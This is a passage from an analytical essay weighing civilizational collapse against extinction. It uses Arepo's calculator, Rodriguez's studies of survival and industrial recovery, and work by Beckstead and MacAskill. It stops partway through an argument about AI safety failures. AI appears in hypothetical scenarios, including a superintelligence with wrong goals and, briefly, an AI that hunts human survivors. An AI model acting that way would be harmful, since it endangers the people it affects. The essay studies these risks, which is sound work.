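The next step is to compare each state with the present one. Arepo assumes that the future has some enormous value if humanity becomes interstellar and negligible value otherwise. Extinction would therefore reduce the chance of that value from 0.52 to zero. A fall to preindustrial technology would reduce it to 0.23, which is 0.56 of the loss from extinction. For a fall to industrial technology, the loss would be 0.48 of that from extinction.

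These weights are outcome-based, because the value of an interstellar future is the same however humanity gets there. Arepo's *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) calls them "units of extinction" and splits the chance of success after a catastrophe into the chance of recovery, which corresponds to $R$, and the chance of flourishing after recovery, which corresponds to $s$. The essay deliberately leaves out the quality of future lives, noting that a lower quality after a catastrophe would strengthen most of its conclusions.

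In the example, the large weights come mostly from a low $s$. A preindustrial civilization has an 83% chance (0.85 × 0.98) of returning to technology as dangerous as today's. If that counts as recovery, $R$ is 0.83. The survivors' chance of success after recovery is then 0.28, compared with 0.52 for the present world, so $s$ is about 0.53. Even if recovery were guaranteed, the weight would be 0.47. If later civilizations had the same prospects in their times of perils as people have today, $s$ would be 1, and the weight of a fall to preindustrial technology would drop from 0.56 to 0.17. The weight of a fall to industrial technology would drop from 0.48 to 0.02.

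The example therefore depends mostly on a pessimistic guess about $s$, and the fruit-picking essay points out that researchers have studied the chance of recovery far more than the chance of flourishing afterwards. Arepo calls the example an early estimate that nobody should take too seriously, and says all the calculator's inputs are ultimately guesses. But Arepo argues that several small guesses are better than one big one, and that people who fund only extinction prevention have already made these guesses without writing them down.

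Arepo also built a fuller version, with about 65 settings, that lets a civilization's prospects change after each collapse. Its results vary widely. One set of inputs came from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Arepo supplied an optimistic set and a pessimistic one, and considers the pessimistic set closer to a best guess.

| Inputs | Chance of becoming interstellar | Cost of a fall to preindustrial technology, in extinctions | Cost of a fall to industrial technology, in extinctions |
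|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version, Arepo's example | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Full version, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Full version, Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Full version, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

These figures measure the loss from a collapse that has already happened. The weight of an event that might cause a collapse is that loss multiplied by the chance that it does. Case B ends industry, so its weight in the simple example is 0.56. Case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, leaves institutions standing, but they could still fail later. If the pandemic has a 2% chance of eventually causing a fall to preindustrial technology, that possibility alone gives it a weight of about 0.011 in the simple example, which is just enough to make system X the better choice. With the optimistic inputs, the weight is about 0.003 and system Y is better.

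The calculator's definition of success also affects the weights. A civilization that recovers and flourishes on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, but never settles another star system or becomes permanently safe, counts as a failure. Someone who would call that a success may think survivors have a much better chance of succeeding.

AI fits the model poorly too. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases pose a continuing danger, which the model can represent as a repeated chance of collapse. Arepo expects advanced AI, by contrast, to lead quickly to extinction, to lasting safety, or to a world much like today's with a powerful new tool. The first release therefore does not model AI separately. Users can only approximate it, for example by raising the chance of extinction in the current time of perils.

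A reader of the fruit-picking essay objected that measuring disasters in units of extinction doesn't show that they matter about as much as extinction, which depends on the numbers. Arepo replied with a rough estimate that a non-extinction catastrophe has a 20% to 35% chance of happening in the next 10 to 20 years and would reduce the chance of flourishing by at least 10%. By the break-even rule, the risk of such catastrophes would be equivalent to an existential risk of at least 2% to 3.5%. Arepo considers this substantially larger than cautious estimates of the existential risk from AI and substantially smaller than the most pessimistic ones.

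### Two improbable disasters in a row

Vasco Grilo, another forum contributor, doubts that repeated collapses matter at all. Grilo estimates the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, and even lower for asteroids and supervolcanoes. These estimates exclude disasters caused by transformative AI.

Arepo replied that point estimates deserve little trust when there is almost no information about the events. Arepo also argued that a disaster could ruin humanity's chances even if it was very unlikely to kill everyone directly. Survivors might be exposed to natural disasters for thousands of years before they rebuilt. They might also have so few resources left that they would live with destructive technology for centuries or longer before they could settle other planets.

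Grilo answered that if one extinction or permanent collapse is astronomically unlikely, the probability of two in a row is that tiny number squared, which is small enough to ignore. The second matters only if the first is reasonably plausible. Arepo conceded that the calculator might not suit someone with Grilo's views, but asked why Grilo thought permanent collapse so unlikely. Grilo said it would take enormous losses of both people and infrastructure, and estimated a chance of about three in a million that the climate effects of a nuclear war will kill half the world's population before 2050.

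Grilo's reasoning works for the total risk but not for the weight. The probability of the first disaster is $p_c$, and the weight describes what follows if that disaster happens. When $p_c$ is three in a million, multiplying it by any weight gives a negligible risk. An AI project with a 5% chance of causing mass death has a much higher $p_c$, so the weight can significantly affect its total risk.

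Squaring also assumes that the second disaster is as unlikely as the first, but the survivors' danger depends on how long they remain exposed. An existential risk of 0.01% per year adds up to about 39% over 5,000 years.

Grilo also questions whether human extinction would do much long-term harm, since another intelligent species could evolve. Using the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out as a guide, Grilo estimates that this would take 132 million years on average. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, the chance that no such species appears is only about 0.05%. Arepo replied that high intelligence might have been an evolutionary accident, and that the Earth may remain suitable for intelligent life for only 100 to 500 million years. Even with Grilo's average, that shorter period raises the chance of no successor to between 2% and 47%.

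## Whether humanity would survive a collapse and rebuild

In the weight formula, $R$ is the probability that survivors regain modern technology or never lose it. Arepo's example implies a value of 0.83 after a fall to preindustrial technology, while Beckstead says only that recovery is significantly more likely than not. To recover, people would have to stay alive, increase in number and rebuild industry, and they could fail at any of these. For example, the 800 million survivors of case B, the AI-triggered war, might have two billion descendants who still farm with oxen because they haven't rebuilt industry.

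Researchers rarely say what they mean by "recovery," as Arepo complains in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. Arepo defines it as a return only to the level of technology at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that a recovered civilization need not have the same institutions or technologies as the old one. A slow recovery lowers $R$ only if something stops the survivors before they finish rebuilding.

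### Staying alive

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) specified the damage from three hypothetical catastrophes and asked whether everyone would die within about a generation if civilization collapsed. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government failing for more than six months. Her study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, was funded by the Forethought Foundation and drew on published research, expert interviews and rough calculations. She calls it a first step because she spent at most 5 to 10 hours on any one question, and only an hour or two on several.

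| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The threshold is this low because a group of 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex, may have the genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, and even a smaller group would not be certain to die out. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

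She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere after the 50% catastrophe, since four billion people would still have their roads, farms and power plants. If it did collapse everywhere, she estimates that leftover supplies would support billions of people for only a few months to a year, and that violent competition would reduce the survivors to between 10 and 100 million. They would have what Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* calls a "grace period," a year to a decade or more when they could live on leftover goods while learning to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how, because one to two billion people live by subsistence farming today.

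Some evidence counts against this optimism. Fit and well-equipped European explorers have starved in places where local people thrived. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have books. She checked a best-selling survival handbook and found almost all the facts that would have saved several such expeditions. But people can read about a skill without acquiring it, and her biggest uncertainty about this scenario is whether she has underestimated how hard it is to live on basic knowledge.

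One reader thought Rodriguez was too pessimistic about the 50% catastrophe, because half as many people would need half as much food and could use the better half of the farmland, oil wells and power plants. Another reader argued that in such a deadly pandemic, frightened workers would stay away from critical industries and the military could not replace them. Absent workers would also be the main threat to $R$ in case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, because with 6% of people dead, nearly everyone needed to run an industrial economy would still be alive. An expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse when 40% of people are dead or not working, but Rodriguez found no written source for that figure.

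The 90% catastrophe has the same death toll as case B. Rodriguez's example is a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Models of a war between the United States and Russia show temperatures falling by 10 to 30°C in the northern hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in much of the south. Some regions, especially Australia and New Zealand, could therefore still grow food. According to the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Australia produces about six times as many calories as its people consume and New Zealand about four times as many. According to the same notes, scientists dispute the nuclear winter models, and some predict considerably less cooling.

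Radioactive fallout would not reach everyone. In one study of a war with 10,000 megatons of bombs, lethal fallout covered about 30% of the northern hemisphere's land. Current US and Russian arsenals total about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales this down to 7.5%. She expects famine and fighting to reduce the 800 million survivors to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. The species would survive at any point in that range, but a few hundred thousand people would find it much harder to rebuild industry than a few hundred million.

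After the 99.99% catastrophe, the survivors might be too scattered to form viable groups. Rodriguez calculates that a group of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another group, and a group of 100 would have to search an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She assumes that the groups want to meet and that no oceans or mountains separate them. She also expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the population to tens of thousands over the following decades. That is close to the range where she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not, so her conclusion about this scenario has little margin for error.

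### Why scattered groups are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez's calculations treat humanity's survivors as many separate groups, all of which would have to fail. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

$$0.99^{800}\approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The number of groups matters a great deal. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. With eight groups of a million, it would be 92%.

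Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the groups' fates are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills every group, and that each group's overall chance of dying out is still 99%. The chance of extinction then rises from 0.03% to slightly more than 5%, almost all of it from the shared disaster.

Uncertainty about how hard life would be has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each group faces the original 99% risk, and a 10% chance that conditions are worse than anyone expected and each group faces a 99.99% risk. A group's average risk barely changes, from 99% to 99.1%, but the chance of extinction becomes

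$$0.9\,(0.99^{800})+0.1\,(0.9999^{800})\approx 0.09$$

Rodriguez says that her calculations underestimate the danger if the groups' fates are correlated. A nuclear winter would affect every group, and psychological trauma might make people everywhere less able to cooperate. An AI that hunted survivors would be an extreme example of a shared threat. But she chose 99% as a pessimistic figure for each group's chance of dying out, and she thinks the chance is at most 90% for groups of 10,000. At 90%, if 800,000 people lived in 80 such groups, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000, provided the groups were independent. Her calculation is good evidence that separate local failures would not end humanity, but it provides little evidence about dangers that reach everyone.

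War among the survivors could be one of those dangers. Rodriguez considers it unlikely that people struggling to feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction, and thinks most survivors would be too spread out for one attack to reach them all. A reader objected that people might regain access to such weapons before they rebuilt law, treaties or a balance of power, and that survivors might fight for revenge even when there was enough food for everyone. Another suggested that groups might attack because each feared the others would strike first.

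Rodriguez was more hopeful about cooperation in a podcast interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She said that looting and fighting are rare after hurricanes and tsunamis, and that people who farm together produce more than people who steal. But hurricane victims can usually expect help from outside, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not, as her 2020 study acknowledges.

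### Food without farms

A worldwide loss of agriculture would threaten every group at once. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asks whether the United States could feed its population without trade in an extreme case where all crops die instantly and nobody can grow more outdoors. US food stocks are lowest in September, just before the corn and soy harvests. With rationing, and after allowing for waste and spoilage, the stored crops, animal products and livestock would last 685 days.

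The most promising replacement is edible bacteria that grow on natural gas. Companies already produce them at industrial scale, mostly for animal feed. Feeding the whole US population this way would require about 16% of the country's annual gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. Growing enough crops under artificial light would take almost seven times the electricity the country now generates.

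Richards concludes that the United States could probably build the factories in time, though with little room for error. The bacteria do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need supplements or other foods. Richards chose the United States because it is probably among the countries best prepared for such a disaster, with large food reserves and diverse industry. Most other large countries have much less stored food per person.

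The plan assumes that the disaster leaves infrastructure undamaged and kills nobody directly. It might therefore work after an AI-assisted attack on crops, at least in some countries. After case B, survivors would no longer have the gas supply, power grid and construction industry that the plan depends on. Losing both industry and agriculture is much more dangerous than losing either one, because each can help people survive without the other.

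### Regaining a large population

If enough people survive, their numbers could recover quickly. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez started from the fastest growth rate in history, about 2.2% per year in the 1960s. At that rate, humanity could make up a 90% loss in about 100 years. At a slower rate, which she associates with preindustrial farming societies, the same recovery would take about 240 years.

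The slower figure still implies population growth of nearly 1% per year, much faster than farming societies managed for most of their history. MacAskill's notes give an average of 0.04% per year from 10,000 BC to AD 1700. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about 5,800 years. For the population to recover in a century or two, survivors would have to keep far more of their children alive than their ancestors did.

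Survivors of a collapse might well recover, because many of the most valuable advances in health are cheap. Rodriguez points to soap, latrines, boiled water and a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water that prevents death from diarrhea. People who remembered that germs cause disease would have an advantage that no preindustrial society had. But they would also have to want enough children, and one reader of her later work worried that birth rates might stay too low to replace each generation.

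MacAskill estimates in his notes that the world had about 80 million people in 2500 BC, roughly as many as would survive a catastrophe that killed 99% of people today. Civilization can therefore exist with a small population. But he also mentions the researcher Matthew van der Merwe's objection that starting with a small population may be very different from being suddenly reduced to one. For comparison, a healthy six-year-old can weigh 20 kilograms, but an adult who shrank to that weight would die.

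### Rebuilding industry

Whether industry would return is harder to predict. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, assumes that survivors lose both industry and farming and start again as hunter-gatherers. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong.

Farming would probably return soon after a collapse, since people in several regions invented it independently once the climate became stable after the last glacial period, about 11,700 years ago. But only one industrial revolution has happened, and nobody knows how much it depended on luck. Some historians think the Roman Empire, or China under the Song dynasty, could have industrialized many centuries before Britain. Song China had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery before its growth stalled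 in the 13th century. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

Beckstead heard the same disagreement when he interviewed historians. David Christian thought that once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, it was essentially bound to learn to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought that nobody would have developed technologies such as computers and antibiotics without Europe's unusual scientific culture. Another reason for caution, from MacAskill's notes, is that societies in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were not close to industrializing.

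Rodriguez puts numbers on this uncertainty by imagining that history runs again many times. If Britain industrialized about when one should have expected, the average wait between farming and industry is around 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, so that industry would appear that early in only 10% of the repeated histories, the average is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower a second attempt would be:

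| Influence | Her estimated effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible rejection of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors makes the second attempt about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first. Industry would return in 100 to 3,700 years if Britain's timing was typical and in 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain was lucky. Most of the speedup comes from the factor for institutions and values, an estimate Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, the second attempt would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first, so it could take longer. Recovery would then take about 1,100 to 18,000 years even if Britain's timing was typical.

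Rodriguez uses the waiting times to estimate the chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster killed everyone. The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. At a much higher risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, her pessimistic waiting times give a chance as low as 32%.

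The 97% figure depends on both the length of the wait and Rodriguez's assumption that industry always returns if people survive long enough, so that only natural extinction can prevent it. If there is a 10% chance that survivors fall into a permanent trap, $R$ cannot be higher than 90%, however safe they are from asteroids. One possible trap is a society that grows barely enough food, so its farmers cannot risk trying new methods and its population stays too small to produce many inventors.

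The extinction rate also comes from a world quite unlike one after a collapse. Survivors might face dangers that early humans did not, such as damaged reactors and leftover weapons. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on societal collapse, criticizes a similar inference called the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from how long it has existed. The chapter questions whether humanity's past and future can follow the same pattern when population and technology have changed so quickly.

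### Why Rodriguez became less optimistic

When she published the draft, Rodriguez said that she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Greenhouse gases could warm the planet enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors could then remain without industry for millennia. The warming could also undermine her argument that farming would return quickly, which assumes a suitable climate.

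MacAskill's notes suggest that even extreme warming would leave some good farmland. The main food crops die at temperatures between 40 and 50°C. With 15°C of warming, parts of the tropics would exceed those limits for some of the year, but North America, Europe and China would not. Heat alone is therefore unlikely to prevent farming everywhere. But food could still be scarce, and people who need nearly all their labor for farming have little left for metalworking or chemistry.

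### Coal, scrap and surviving knowledge

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimates that the chance of recovery is about 95% if survivors have easily accessible coal and about 90% if they don't. These are quick judgments rather than results from a model. The difference still matters for a risk budget because lacking the coal doubles the chance of permanent failure, from about 5% to about 10%. If a project has a 5% chance of causing case B, failed recovery adds 0.25 percentage points to the total with the coal and 0.5 without it.

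Miners have already used up many of the easiest deposits, but plenty of coal remains near the surface. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850, according to Rodriguez. According to MacAskill's notes, the surface coal remaining in 2010 contained an estimated 7,800 exajoules of energy. That is slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Survivors of a collapse today would probably have enough coal for one recovery. A later collapse would be more dangerous if people had burned the surface coal by then.

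In his 2015 Aeon essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell asked what survivors could do without these fuels. In a 2022 Twitter post, MacAskill praised it as the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of, and regretted its conclusion that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult. The main problem is producing the large amounts of heat needed to make steel, bricks and cement, since waterwheels and windmills supply motion or electricity instead.

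Survivors could burn charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter and cleaner than coal. Britain turned to coal because it was easier to obtain than timber. A society relying on charcoal would therefore need large, well-managed forests, and would have to divide its land between fuel and food. MacAskill's notes list countries that industrialized mostly without coal. Argentina and Brazil used hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines used oil. But these countries could buy machines and learn methods from places that had already industrialized, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

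Metal would be easier to find than it was the first time, because cities contain so much of it. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to develop the first precise metal screw thread, which later made it possible to cut many more, but survivors could take one from an old machine. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. These civilians already understood electricity, but their work shows how useful leftover parts can be.

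Some of what a collapsed civilization left behind would not last long. According to MacAskill's notes, modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after about 20 years, although buildings can remain standing much longer. Iron and steel can last for centuries or more. Survivors would inherit machines they could copy if rebuilding took a few generations, but most of what remained after several thousand years would be raw material.

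Books could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, while MacAskill's notes give a minimum of 230,000 based on limited data. Even if the lower number is right, it is hard to imagine a war destroying every book on basic science. Fire and damp would ruin many books later, but Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

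People have sometimes lost useful skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make the material well. Islanders in part of Vanuatu forgot how to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish. Small populations are especially vulnerable because most students end up less skilled than their teachers. A skill improves only if a few students surpass their teachers, which happens less often when there are fewer students.

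Rodriguez replies that none of these societies had libraries full of technical books. Her point is strong for germ theory or crop rotation, which people can learn from a page, but weaker for surgery, chipmaking or running a power grid, where much of the knowledge exists only in the habits of people who work together. She told Wiblin and Harris that the rarest skills are mostly less important than common ones, and that thousands of trained chemists would survive even if 99% of people died. She thinks survivors would certainly begin to lose critical skills if about 99.99% of people died. Case B would leave many more survivors than that at first, but the famine after it could leave only a few hundred thousand.

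*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates ten possible civilizations over 1,000 years. One of them collapses twice on average but keeps its technology running about 87% of the time. If it regains 15% or less of its resource base after each collapse, it quickly uses up what it has and goes through three cycles instead of two. The researchers chose these recovery rates as inputs, so the simulation cannot show how much real survivors would regain. Rodriguez expects enough resources to rebuild once or a few times but is much less sure about many times. The availability of resources also affects how safely a recovered civilization could progress further.

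### What history can show

History has examples of both fast and slow recovery. The atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, yet trains ran again on about the second day, and the city restored power to many surviving homes within about a month. According to MacAskill's notes, the population was 357,000 in 1955, higher than estimates from before the bombing, but some early services operated only partially and large parts of the city remained in ruins for years.

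Rome recovered much more slowly than Hiroshima. It had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not exceed that number again until the 1930s. But advanced societies survived elsewhere, so Europeans did not have to rediscover everything for themselves. Between the 8th and 12th centuries, the largest libraries in the Muslim world held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. Hiroshima could also get help from the rest of Japan. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no intact society to provide food, tools or teachers.

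The Black Death is a closer parallel because it struck so many societies within a few years. Beckstead cites estimates that it killed 30% to 60% of Europeans and 17% to 45% of all people between 1346 and 1350. Civilization continued, and some economic historians argue that the plague encouraged growth because it left more land per survivor and raised wages. According to Rodriguez, the economist Gregory Clark found that the gains disappeared within a century.

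This is fairly good evidence that humanity could recover from case A, which would kill a smaller share of people and leave institutions standing. It is weaker evidence about case B, because the plague left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most survivors already knew how to produce food without electricity, fuel or distant suppliers. They also had no industrial economy to lose, whereas a modern city depends on many systems that fail together. However, modern survivors would have medical and scientific knowledge that medieval people lacked.

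Beckstead concludes that there is essentially no precedent for a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people in the modern world. The Black Death came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, and the world wars and the 1918 influenza killed much smaller shares of humanity. He compares people today to someone growing a redwood from a sapling with little experience or understanding of saplings. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches, it might survive, but its owner could not be confident that it would still become a great tree.

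The analogy is a reason to be uncertain about $R$, but not to think it is low. Survivors would have strong advantages, and most of the evidence favors eventual recovery from case B. But a risk budget can require much more confidence in recovery than this evidence provides. If case B is ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, $R$ has to exceed 99% for failed recoveries to add less than a tenth to the existential risk. Neither the calculations nor the historical examples come close to showing that $R$ is that high.

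## Whether a survived catastrophe raises or lowers later existential risk

Survivors who regain modern technology also regain the means to destroy themselves. In the weight formula, $s$ is below 1 if a disaster makes a later existential catastrophe more likely and above 1 if it makes one less likely. The value of $s$ matters even for case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, which would leave modern technology in place.

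In *The Precipice*, Ord calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely an existential risk factor. He measures a factor's contribution by how much today's total existential risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if no such war could happen. Since he puts the total at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for more than one percentage point. The guess includes the effects of arms races and failures to cooperate that happen without any fighting, so it doesn't show how much a particular war would change $s$.

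### A second disaster in a weakened world

One disaster can shut down the systems that keep another danger in check. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a world where governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gas emissions continue. The particles fall out within about five years, so governments have to keep spraying. If a pandemic or nuclear war stops them, temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times as fast as the planet was warming when the paper appeared. Farmers who have already lost fuel, fertilizer and climate forecasts then have to guess which crops to plant, and the right crop for a region might change every few years.

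A spraying program with broad support could end worse than a fragile one. If one country ran the program alone, a local crisis could stop it, but other countries could take over or phase it out slowly. A program run by a broad coalition would probably survive a disaster on the scale of either world war, but anything large enough to stop it would also leave few people able to restart it.

Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction in this scenario, but they think survivors might adapt and use what they learned to build a stronger civilization. Two disasters can also partly offset each other. If a nuclear war stopped the spraying, smoke from burning cities would counteract some of the warming, though temperatures would first plunge and then climb.

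Governments may never cool the planet this way, but people already have to guard nuclear weapons, run reactors and secure laboratory stocks of dangerous viruses. After case B, the AI-triggered war that kills 90% of people, most of the guards and technicians would be dead. A virus that escaped and killed the survivors would count only against $R$, the chance of recovery, if they had not yet rebuilt, and only against $s$ if they had.

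### More years of danger and worse decisions

A disaster can also lengthen the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself. Beckstead points out that innovative science happens in fairly few places and depends on skills that scientists pass directly to their students. A disaster that hit those places hard could stall research for decades. But people don't need new science to copy existing weapons, so the yearly danger could stay high while work on defenses made no progress.

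Suppose the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% and the stall in case A adds ten years to the dangerous period. The chance of surviving that period falls by about 1%, which gives the pandemic a weight of about 0.01 and makes the earlier choice between systems X and Y roughly a tie. This estimate assumes that the stall doesn't also delay dangerous inventions. If it delays new weapons and the defenses against them equally, the number of dangerous years stays the same and so does $s$.

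Survivors might also trust each other less. Beckstead worries that an extreme catastrophe could reverse the long decline in wars between states while technology continued to advance. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons program. A similar program with better biotechnology could be far more destructive, and the catastrophe would already have weakened its victims.

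Beckstead makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a significantly greater danger if less capable and thoughtful scientists built it under an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists built it in open societies. A disaster could therefore worsen the odds more if conditions before it were good. Beckstead wrote in 2015 that conditions were favorable by historical standards. Someone who thinks AI companies are already racing recklessly would expect a smaller drop in $s$.

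### Arepo's resource-depletion model

Arepo's essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* tries to put numbers on the danger of going through the nuclear age twice. If $r$ is the yearly chance that people use technology to wreck their civilization, and $N$ is the number of years before they can settle other stars, then

$$\text{chance of success}=(1-r)^N$$

Each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach by burning fossil fuels, washing phosphorus into the sea and scattering metals. Arepo therefore multiplies the number of dangerous years by a constant $f$, called friction, after each collapse. If the first civilization faces $N$ dangerous years, the second faces $Nf$, the third $Nf^2$, and so on.

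In the most striking example, $r$ is 0.1% and a civilization needs 120 years to get from its first nuclear weapons to safety. Arepo chose 120 years, half in jest, by doubling Elon Musk's forecast for a Mars colony. Humanity has already survived 80 of those years, so it has 40 left and a 96% chance of success. If civilization collapses and the next one develops 16 times as slowly, its dangerous period lasts 1,920 years and its chance of success is 15%. The collapse costs

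$$\frac{96-15}{96}\approx 0.84$$

of what extinction would cost. The calculation assumes that survivors always recover, so the loss comes entirely from $s$.

Most of this result comes from the 16-fold slowdown, as the same formula shows with smaller values:

| Slowdown after the collapse | Dangerous years | Chance of success | Cost of the collapse, in extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 89% | 0.07 |
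| 1.4 times | 170 | 84% | 0.12 |
| 4 times | 480 | 62% | 0.35 |
| 16 times | 1,920 | 15% | 0.84 |

Even without a slowdown, the collapse is a setback, because the survivors' descendants have to live through the first 80 years again. The 16-fold case describes a world that gets most of its energy from solar power with no gains in efficiency, or one where several shortages make each other worse. Arepo thinks the true figure could be higher, but says it is extremely hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. The evidence that survivors would have enough surface coal for one more recovery is a reason to expect a smaller slowdown after the first collapse.

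The size of the slowdown matters less if the yearly risk is high. Arepo's highest figure for $r$, 1.6%, comes mostly from Cold War near misses, including the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. Arepo estimates from such cases that the world had only a 35% chance of reaching the present without a nuclear war. At 1.6% per year, even a 1.4-fold slowdown cuts the chance of success from 52% to 6%, so the collapse counts as 0.88 of an extinction.

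The model also keeps the yearly risk constant, although people who remembered a collapse might be more careful. Halving that risk would raise the second civilization's chance in the 16-fold case from 15% to 38%. To get back to 96%, that civilization would have to cut the yearly risk to about 1/48 of its original level, because it has 48 times as many years to survive.

In the essay, Arepo illustrates the idea with a civilization that lives on the fruit of an enormous apple tree. It picks the lowest apples first and needs ever longer ladders to reach the rest. One reader objected that this is a story about recovery, since people who have rebuilt the tall ladders are no worse off than before, and Arepo agreed. The reader also thought that the text is about resources running out, while the equation is about repeated catastrophes setting civilization back. Depletion enters the equation only through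 the friction multiplier, which nobody knows how to estimate.

Another reader suggested that friction and yearly risk might depend on each other. A society with few resources might have to live more sustainably, which could make it less likely to collapse. Or people might find old nuclear weapons long before they could build their own, and so face nuclear danger earlier than their ancestors did. Arepo treats the two numbers as independent to keep the model simple.

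Leftover materials could also speed up a second civilization, though Arepo doubts they would help for long. If each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal and people recycle it every ten years, half is gone in about 130 years. That loss is a serious problem for a civilization that needs 1,920 years to reach safety, but much less serious for one that needs 170.

### Whether delay would help

Beckstead also considers how a disaster could make the future safer. It might set back industry more than it set back science and social progress, so people would be more mature when they reached dangerous technologies such as advanced AI.

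He doubts that the extra time would help much. Preparing for a technology decades in advance is hard because nobody knows what work will be needed, and much of that work gets easier as the technology approaches. He thinks having good people and institutions in charge would help more reliably, and a catastrophe could damage both.

This reply is more convincing for the pandemic (case B) than for the war (case A). The war would destroy most of the institutions that could use the extra time. The pandemic might interrupt chip production for a few years and leave nearly all AI safety researchers alive, and those years could be valuable if the researchers were close to solving important problems. But the pandemic would interrupt their work too, and governments might have little attention to spare for AI.

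### The "climb to Armageddon" argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that preventing small disasters could make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she gets it, she may die instead of breaking a few bones. They suggest that safety measures could similarly let developers build more powerful AI systems before the first serious failure. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, the death toll in case D, the attack on infrastructure.

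The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
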